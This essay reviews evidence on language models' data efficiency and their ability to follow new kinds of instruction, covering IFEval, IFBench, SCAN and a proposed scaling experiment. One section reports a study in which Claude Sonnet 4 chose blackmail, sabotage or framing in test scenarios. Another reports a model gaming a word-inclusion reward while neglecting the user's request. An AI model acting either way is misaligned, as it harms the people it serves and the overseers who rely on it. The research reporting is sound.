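With a tenfold gain in data efficiency, a seven-year-old's 112 million tokens would be equivalent to about 1.1 billion. Induction heads, the parts of a network that continue patterns from the prompt, first appeared at more than twice that amount, 2.5 billion tokens, in the work that Charpentier and colleagues cite. All of these efficiency estimates are about loss, so it is unknown whether the gain would carry over to skills like continuing patterns.

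Loss is an odd measure for comparing language models with people. Gwern points out that even GPT-2 seems to be better than people at predicting the next token, although people were far better at almost everything else. Judged by loss, children would have no advantage over language models. Patel's calculation shows that adding parameters can't make up for much missing text when the aim is to predict text. But his claim that humans are on a different curve also depends on how prediction relates to the abilities people care about, which the formula doesn't show.

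Frank found that word learning speeds up in children but not in models, which supports Patel's claim more directly. However, Frank's models were too small to show whether learning would speed up in much larger ones.

### Whether the brain has a better learning method

Models learn by backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts that parameter accordingly. Neuroscientists don't know what the brain does instead, but it may be something much better.

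Gwern finds it hard to believe that the brain has a better learning rule than backpropagation. Researchers have proposed biologically realistic learning rules since 1949, and in his view none has beaten backpropagation. Human brains also look like enlarged primate brains, with no obvious new feature that would explain why people learn so much more. Knoche adds that rules suited to nerve cells have to cope with noise and slow communication, which are much smaller problems for computer chips. These points are evidence against the rules people have proposed, but only weak evidence against a rule nobody has discovered yet.

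Knoche's own candidate explanation is planning. A program can learn a model of how its surroundings respond and then practise inside that model, so it gets a lot of training from a little real experience. EfficientZero V2, a program of this kind, had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games and beat the human score on 15. It did terribly on some others, including Private Eye, where rewards are rare and it scored 100 points against a human's 70,000 or so. Language models have no comparable stage in their training, and Knoche expects adding one would close part of the gap.

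Byrnes thinks imagined experience should be counted along with real experience. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest internally, Byrnes says, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. A person playing through a chess game in her head also gives little attention to anything else, so imagined practice replaces other experience instead of adding to it. Byrnes thinks such methods are useful to engineers who are short of data but mostly irrelevant to comparing machines with people.

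He also rejects the idea that the brain is just an enormous language model, though he admits the idea is coherent. People keep learning all their lives, they plan, and they don't learn by copying as language models do in pretraining. The cortex's circuits also look nothing like a language model's layers.

Knoche and Byrnes disagree less than this suggests. Byrnes accepts that some of the usual comparisons are unfair, and Knoche grants that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. They disagree about how exotic those ideas will be and how much computation they will need. Knoche expects familiar ingredients that save data by using more computation, while Byrnes expects a new method so efficient that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. On either view, scale alone in the strict sense would not fully close the gap.

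Gwern proposes combining size with a change of method. The proposal starts from experiments in which a small network learns arithmetic. The network first memorizes its exercises and gets new ones wrong. After much more training, it sometimes finds a general procedure and begins to get new ones right. Researchers call this grokking, and strong weight decay makes it more likely.

Gwern thinks the same might happen with language if someone trained a network of 10 to 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million varied words. The size of the adjustments would rise and fall in cycles, with large ones pushing the network out of solutions based on memory and small ones letting it settle into more general solutions. It would remember few facts but apply what it had learned more widely, as people do. If he is right, such a model might also more easily end a proverb with the "wrong" word, since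 its memory of the original would be weaker.

Nobody has trained such a model. Gwern suggests a cheap trial on difficult arithmetic, and sees the work by Kim and colleagues and the NanoGPT Slowrun as consistent with his idea. Both support combining large models with little text and strong weight decay. But the models in both were thousands of times smaller than the one he has in mind, and their gains didn't come from a sudden change in how a network solved problems.

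### Learning from the prompt

A seven-year-old learning a new board game already knows what a turn is and what it means to win. A pretrained model can also draw on a great deal of earlier learning. Knoche argues that the fair comparison is therefore between the child's late learning and the model's in-context learning.

By that comparison, most of the gap disappears. A model can often learn an invented notation from a single example, or use an unfamiliar software tool correctly after reading the instructions once. Gwern mentions a model that learned an unknown language from a book. He thinks models learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do when the comparison is fair, for instance when experimenters remove the background knowledge that gives people an advantage.

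*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) measured the difference with the number game. Players see one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judge which other numbers fit it. If the only number shown is 16, the concept might be even numbers, powers of two or numbers close to 16. The experimenters compared the answers of people and a GPT model with those of a statistical model that weighs each possible concept by how plausible it is and how well it explains the examples.

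People's answers were close to the statistical model's after one example. GPT's answers started further away but were about as close after four. That difference is very small compared with a factor of 320,000. It may even overstate how slowly GPT learns, because if GPT started with a bias toward different concepts, its answers would also differ most from the statistical model's when it had seen few examples.

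Following instructions also requires this kind of learning. A model asked for an essay without the letter "e" must apply that rule at once, with the parameters it already has. Its success depends more on how well it uses the prompt than on how much text it took to learn English.

Patel replies that models remain slow learners even after pretraining. Companies hire specialists to teach them skills as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. Patel compares a model to a student who needs decades of courses and millions of practice tasks to learn to format a document.

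Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a similar example. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design most of them use, because they have seen millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. The paper that introduced the Transformer would not have been enough. Models also retain what they learn from a prompt only while the text remains in their context, whereas a child who learns a board game on Monday can usually still play it on Tuesday.

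Patel and Forethought are right that permanent learning is expensive, but models could learn from less data than companies buy. Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. With 4 billion tokens and the usual settings, its average score on three maths tests rose from 24% to 31%. Using smaller batches and repeating the data raised the score to 36%, and averaging eight such models raised it to 41%, slightly above the 39% from ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens. Much of the data in the ordinary run was therefore needed only because the training method was wasteful.

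Companies may also be paying for examples more to make a model reliable than to teach it the skill initially. A model might format a document correctly in seven attempts out of ten after one explanation, but need thousands of examples to do so in 99 out of 100. In that case, the examples would be evidence that the model needs a lot of data to become consistent, which is a different weakness from being unable to understand what to do.

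Forethought expects models to keep learning less efficiently than people for now, but thinks AI systems could eventually help find a better learning algorithm. Such an algorithm could spread quickly from one field to others. For example, the same learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

### Slow learning and reliable learning

None of these explanations has to be right for a model to become reliable, because how fast a learner improves and how good it can eventually become are separate questions. Suppose a learner's rate of instruction-following failure depends on the amount of data, D, like this:

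failure rate = f + c/D^k

In this formula, f is the failure rate that remains however much data there is, and c and k set how much data a learner needs to get close to f. A learner that needs 100,000 times as much data as another has a much larger c, but its f could be the same or even lower. The comparison with a child is evidence about c and perhaps k. Showing that models have a ceiling would require finding that failure rates level off as data and size increase.

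Slow learning can still set a practical limit if the data runs out. Suppose f is zero and every tenfold increase in text halves a model's failures. A model that fails 4% of requests after 10 trillion tokens would need 100 trillion to reach 2% and a quadrillion to reach 1%. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. At that rate, web text would take about 78 years to grow tenfold. A developer who had already used all of it would have to change the method or wait that long for the next halving.

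The shortage affects some instructions more than others. Programs can supply endless practice with word limits and banned letters, so inefficient learning only makes training on those more expensive. Inefficiency matters much more for instructions that no program can check and that few people have written examples of. Patel thinks people in some jobs, including software engineering, face problems every day that are very different from anything in the training data.

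## Whether models can follow kinds of instruction they were not trained on

Two models can seem equally reliable in everyday use even if only one has learned a general skill of following instructions. Suppose both follow 95% of instructions of familiar kinds, but the model with the general skill follows 90% of instructions of new kinds, while the other, which has learned one kind at a time, follows only 30%. If one request in 20 is of a new kind, their overall rates are 94.75% and 91.75%, a difference few users would notice. On a test that contains only new kinds, the gap is 60 percentage points.

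New kinds of instruction therefore distinguish between the two views better than familiar ones, because Marcus can attribute any improvement on familiar kinds to patching. New wording alone doesn't make an instruction a new kind. If a model has practised leaving out the letter "e", a ban on "t" is still a familiar kind of instruction.

### A test made of new constraints

The usual test of precise instruction following is IFEval, from 2023. Its 541 prompts contain constraints from 25 templates, such as a maximum number of sentences, and short programs check the responses. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

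High IFEval scores may partly reflect practice on its 25 constraint templates. The report on one large model, Nemotron-4, describes making training data from IFEval's list of constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, a test with 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks. A response might need two statements for every question, a French word at regular intervals, or every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). Each of the 300 prompts adds one or two of these constraints to a real chatbot request that had never been released, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

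Models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they learned its particular constraints instead of a general skill.

The drop alone doesn't establish that, because the new constraints are also harder. The team deliberately included challenging ones, and even a model with a fully general skill might struggle to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

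Difficulty can matter a lot even when every prompt is new. *When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, 2025) tested 256 models on 20 new prompts, because models may have trained on published tests. The models passed 67% of the tests of following constraints but only 12% of those that involved manipulating strings of letters, such as reversing part of a word. Two-thirds of the models could find the first prime number after 10,000. Novelty can't explain the difference, since all the prompts were equally new. Models' poor access to the letters inside their tokens probably explains much of it.

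Pyatkin and colleagues provide better evidence of narrow learning in an experiment that changed only the numbers in the constraints. For example, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse on IFEval than a model trained on the test range, so some of what the models learned was evidently tied to particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

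### How far practice carries over

The team also wrote 29 constraint types for training, none of which appears in IFBench. They combined these with the 25 from IFEval and trained models by reinforcement learning, using programs to check the responses. The table shows the results for a version of Tülu 3 that had not been through its final stage of training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
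| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench, all constraints | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench, format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, choice of words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Training on some constraints clearly helped with others. *VerIF* (2025) reports a similar result. After reinforcement learning on five constraint types, the model improved on most of the types in IFEval, including some it had not been trained on, though it improved more on those it had. Pyatkin and colleagues also got better results by training on up to five or six constraints at once than on up to three, although neither test combines more than three.

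The new constraints still closely resembled the training constraints. The same team wrote both lists, and designed the training constraints to teach copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests. A model that had learned many separate cases would probably do somewhat better on similar ones.

Some of the gain also came from neglecting the request itself. One trained model was asked what price would earn a flower shop the most profit and told to include certain words in its answer. It wrote "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" over and over. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

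When the team added a reward for good answers, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%, 4.5 points above the starting level. Without that reward, the gain was 19 points. Much of the 19-point gain may therefore have come from neglecting the user's request. However, the runs differed in other ways, and another run without the reward reached only 30.6%.

### Newer models on the same test

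Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, published scores in May 2026 that the testing company Artificial Analysis had measured:

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3–58.6% |

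The scores vary much more between developers than between models from the same developer. Google's Flash-Lite did as well as its Pro model, and Anthropic's three models scored within about four points of one another. Flash-Lite and Haiku are presumably much smaller than Pro and Opus.

General ability doesn't explain the ranking either. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but Gemini scored more than 18 points higher on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says that training for coding and tool use rarely improves instruction following as a by-product. This weakens the case that larger, more capable models will become good at following instructions without special attention to it.

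These scores are much weaker evidence about new kinds of instruction than the 2025 scores were. Pyatkin and colleagues had published the test, its checking programs and their training method ten months earlier, so any developer could have used them in training. A score of 83% might reflect a general skill or thorough training on these 58 constraints, and an outsider cannot tell which.

### Instructions that go against training

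Another way to find unfamiliar instructions is to ask for the opposite of what developers teach. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, noticed that people who write example responses for instruction tuning share an ideal of correct, tidy answers, with lists where they would help and comments in code. The team wrote 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that called for answers that depart from this ideal.

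In some test prompts, the model must write code without comments, or give ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks. In others, it must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five wrong. One prompt includes a passage that names H. G. Wells as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model must answer from the passage alone. Other language models graded the responses and agreed with human experts about 98% of the time.

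Models ranked quite differently on the new test than on IFEval. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without written reasoning fell from 5th to 13th, and Kimi K2 fell from 8th to 12th. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a reasoning model from ByteDance, rose from 12th to 6th. OpenAI's o3 came first on both tests. Changes in rank can exaggerate differences because many models have similar IFEval scores, but scores on the new test were far apart, ranging in English from 30.4 out of 100 for a smaller Qwen3 model to 75.7 for o3.

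The Qwen3 results show the effects of size and reasoning side by side (English scores):

| Parameters | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 30.4 | 49.2 |
| 235 billion | 40.3 | 54.2 |

Models with nearly eight times as many parameters scored 5 to 10 points higher, while reasoning added 14 to 19 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model draft an answer, detect that it has followed its usual pattern, and correct the draft.

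Most of these models seem to have some ability to follow such instructions. When five models tried each question 32 times and only the best attempt counted, four scored around 90 or higher. They seem to fail more because a habit usually overrides the instruction than because they cannot understand it.

The test has its own confound, since it measures how well models resist habits as well as how well they follow unfamiliar instructions. One of its eight categories also fits poorly with instruction following. It consists of multiple-choice questions with no correct option, and the model is supposed to object without being told to. Claude 4 Opus correctly worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, saw that 75 wasn't an option, and chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". That is a poor answer, but it doesn't break an explicit instruction.

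### The argument that networks have no rules

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a reason to expect neural networks to learn case by case. A person who knows what "run twice" means and then learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". They treat "twice" as the rule "do x, then do x again", where x can be any action. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network learns only associations between things that appeared together in its training, so it has no general rule to apply to "dax". Marcus made related arguments in 1998 and 2003.

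Following a new instruction often depends on handling a slot that can be filled with something new. For example, the instruction "Never use the word x" is useful only if it works when x is a word that nobody has banned before.

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the argument into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a network must translate each command into a sequence drawn from six basic actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk.

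Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, to carry out commands. When the networks trained on a random 80% of the commands and were tested on the rest, the best one got 99.8% right. In a second experiment, the networks learned "jump" only as a command on its own, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. They were then tested on commands such as "jump twice", and the best of 180 network designs got 1.2% right.

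The commands were no more complicated than before, and the networks had seen "twice" with every other verb. But nothing in their training had required them to treat "jump" as the same sort of word as "walk". When the experimenters added a few combined "jump" commands to the training, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38% with eight examples, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. A learner that had a rule for "twice" would not need so many examples. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks lacked the ability to extract systematic rules, and suggested that this might be why they need so much data.

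### Changing the training instead of the network

Six years later, the same two researchers produced a network that passed. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a small standard Transformer, with 1.4 million parameters and no special components for handling rules, and changed what it was trained on.

Each of the network's 100,000 training tasks had its own invented language. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", so "dax fep" gave three red circles. The network saw up to 14 examples and then had to carry out new commands in that language. Memorizing the meaning of "dax" was useless because it changed from task to task. The network could lower its loss only by working out what each word meant from the examples and combining the meanings.

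Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a language of this kind, with 14 examples to study. The people got 80.7% of the new commands right and the network got 82.4%. The scores are close partly because the researchers had included typical human mistakes in the network's training, at about the rate people make them. When the best version of the network gave its most probable answer to each command, every answer was right.

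The researchers also adapted the method to SCAN. The same type of Transformer failed 99.27% of the "jump" commands with ordinary training and 0.22% with the new training. Since the design was the same in both cases, the rule was missing because of the training. The improvement required no increase in size, and it is strong evidence against the claim that such networks cannot learn rules with slots.

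However, the network failed every test in SCAN that required longer sequences of actions than it had practised, and every test with new sentence structures in COGS, a similar set of tasks. Lake and Baroni say their method doesn't automatically handle forms of generalization the network hasn't practised. A sceptic could fairly say that the network learned one general skill because two people who understood that skill designed 100,000 exercises for it.

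Children don't study thousands of invented languages either, but the researchers suggest that children may still improve through practice, since they get better at learning and combining words as they grow.

### Whether size and variety are enough

Developers of large models mostly rely on ordinary training, so it matters whether that also produces the skill as models and data grow. Early evidence was discouraging. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on translating new combinations of phrases into formal notation. After further training on the task, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, according to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023). Size did help when the models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller models with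 further training still beat them.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, are more optimistic. They built families of artificial tasks by combining a fixed set of parts, trained simple networks on some combinations and tested them on others. Making the networks larger improved performance on the test combinations, and so did training on more combinations.

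Their explanation is that, as the number of parts grows, learning how the parts combine eventually takes fewer neurons than memorizing every combination. There are 560 ways to choose three parts from 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32, so doubling the number of parts gives a network about nine times as many combinations to memorize. But Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate all the tasks in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of parts, so a network that learns how the parts combine needs only about twice as many neurons when the parts double.

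Their result holds only if every part appears somewhere in training and no group of parts appears only with one another. By analogy, a language model trained separately on word limits, banned letters and writing in German might combine all three. The result gives no reason to expect the model to handle a constraint that depends on something absent from its training.

Extra data helps mainly when it adds variety. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models lost 27 to 95% of their accuracy on combinations of features they had not seen together. Adding more pictures of the same combinations wasn't enough to fix this, but adding pictures of more combinations helped.

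*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) found the same for sentence structure. In COGS, a model trains on sentences such as "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the longer noun phrase is always the object, and must then interpret "The pizza in the oven burned", where such a phrase is the subject. Small Transformers usually fail, and some researchers have blamed their design. Moisio and colleagues added natural variety to the training data, including adjectives, plurals and different tenses. The more ways of building a noun phrase the data included, the better the models handled the new structure. Across more than a hundred versions of SCAN, variety helped with new structures as much as with new words.

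These findings partly support the case for scale, because a bigger collection of text usually has more variety, with more kinds of sentence and more kinds of request. But a developer who adds another million examples of the same 25 constraints adds hardly any variety. Extra parameters add none, though they may help a model use the variety in its data. In the FLAN experiments, for instance, instruction tuning made only the two largest models better at types of task it had left out.

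### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has compared training a model on examples similar to the test with training it on the principles behind them, though its experiments concern ethical conduct rather than instruction following. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with fictional scenarios that give a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

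The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant resisted, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1%. But the models trained on these scenarios did not improve on automated audits that looked for bad behaviour in other situations.

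A different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked better. These conversations looked quite unlike the test, because the assistant was never tempted itself and used no tools. Training on them lowered the misbehavior rate on the original scenarios as much as training on the larger scenario set did, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also misbehaved least on the audits.

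One would expect this pattern if the first method had fixed individual cases and the second had taught something more general. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, training on advice about the same subjects gave a rate of 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Nobody has shown that the same approach would help with word limits or banned letters. A model can already explain why a user might want a 50-word answer, and being given an explanation won't help it count the words. The approach might help more with instructions that require judgement, such as "be tactful".

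### How new a new instruction is

A model can look more general than it is if its training data included test questions. Suppose a model has seen 40% of a test's questions with their answers and gets all of those right, but only half of the others. It scores 70%, and readers can't detect the leak from the score alone. Developers can train on test questions by accident, because questions posted online end up in the next collection of web text.

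The unreleased requests in IFBench prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but it can still be trained on the same 58 constraint types. This training helps users who want those constraints followed, though the improvement isn't evidence that the model can follow new types of constraint.

Pretraining makes it hard to tell whether a kind of instruction is new to a model. Trillions of tokens of text probably include essays without the letter "e", poems whose lines spell out a name, and discussions of how to write them. Moisio and colleagues cite an experiment in which pretrained models easily handled sentence structures in the COGS benchmark that small Transformers trained from scratch could not. The pretraining text already contained those structures, so the models' success shows that the text was broad enough, not that the models could handle unfamiliar ones.

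That makes it hard for sceptics to say what would count as a fair test. They can attribute success to memory if a test requires nothing beyond what the training text contains, but no learner could be expected to pass a test that requires something completely absent from it. The most useful tests lie in between and use a new rule to combine familiar parts, as Lake and Baroni's invented languages do. In 2023 Lake and Baroni described GPT-4's ability to do this as at best an open question, but that model is now several generations old.

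### An experiment that could separate the views

A better test would keep post-training fixed, vary the size of the pretrained model, and score only types of constraint that the models were not trained on. Existing studies each do part of this. Pyatkin and colleagues controlled which constraints the models were trained on, but their trained models all had about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The FLAN experiments varied model size, but measured performance on whole types of task rather than how well models followed constraints.

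The experiment would start with a family of models that share a design and were pretrained on the same text. It would need at least five sizes, with the largest at least 100 times as large as the smallest, to show whether failures level off. Each model would then be instruction-tuned on the same examples in the same order. Reinforcement learning would be less suitable because larger models get more useful feedback from it.

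Researchers would also write 80 constraint types and divide them at random into two sets, A and B, keeping closely related types, such as word counts and sentence counts, in the same set. At each model size, they would train one copy on set A and another on set B, then test both on all 80. Each constraint would be familiar to one copy and new to the other, so the familiar and new constraints would be equally hard. This would remove the main weakness of comparing IFEval with IFBench. Writing some of the constraints after pretraining had finished would reduce the chance that they appeared in the pretraining data.

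With invented numbers, the two views might predict failure rates like these:

| Parameters | Practised types, either view | New types, if scale is enough | New types, if something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 billion | 10% | 30% | 48% |
| 100 billion | 5% | 15% | 41% |
| 1 trillion | 2.5% | 7.5% | 38% |

In the third column, every tenfold increase in size halves the failure rate. In the last column, it halves only the part of the rate above 35%, so the rate never falls below that.

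The number of constraint types would matter more than the number of prompts. If failure rates on different types typically vary by 30 points around the average, the average over 80 types would be uncertain by about 3.4 points (30/√80), however many prompts each type has. With 40 types, the uncertainty would be 4.7 points. Either number of types would be enough to distinguish 15% from 41%.

The researchers could repeat the experiment with models trained on 10, 20 or 40 types of instruction, keeping the total number of examples the same. If failures on new types fell as the training became more varied but hardly changed with model size, the problem would be too little variety in post-training. If failures levelled off however varied the training and however large the model, the case that models need a different learning algorithm or architecture would be much stronger.
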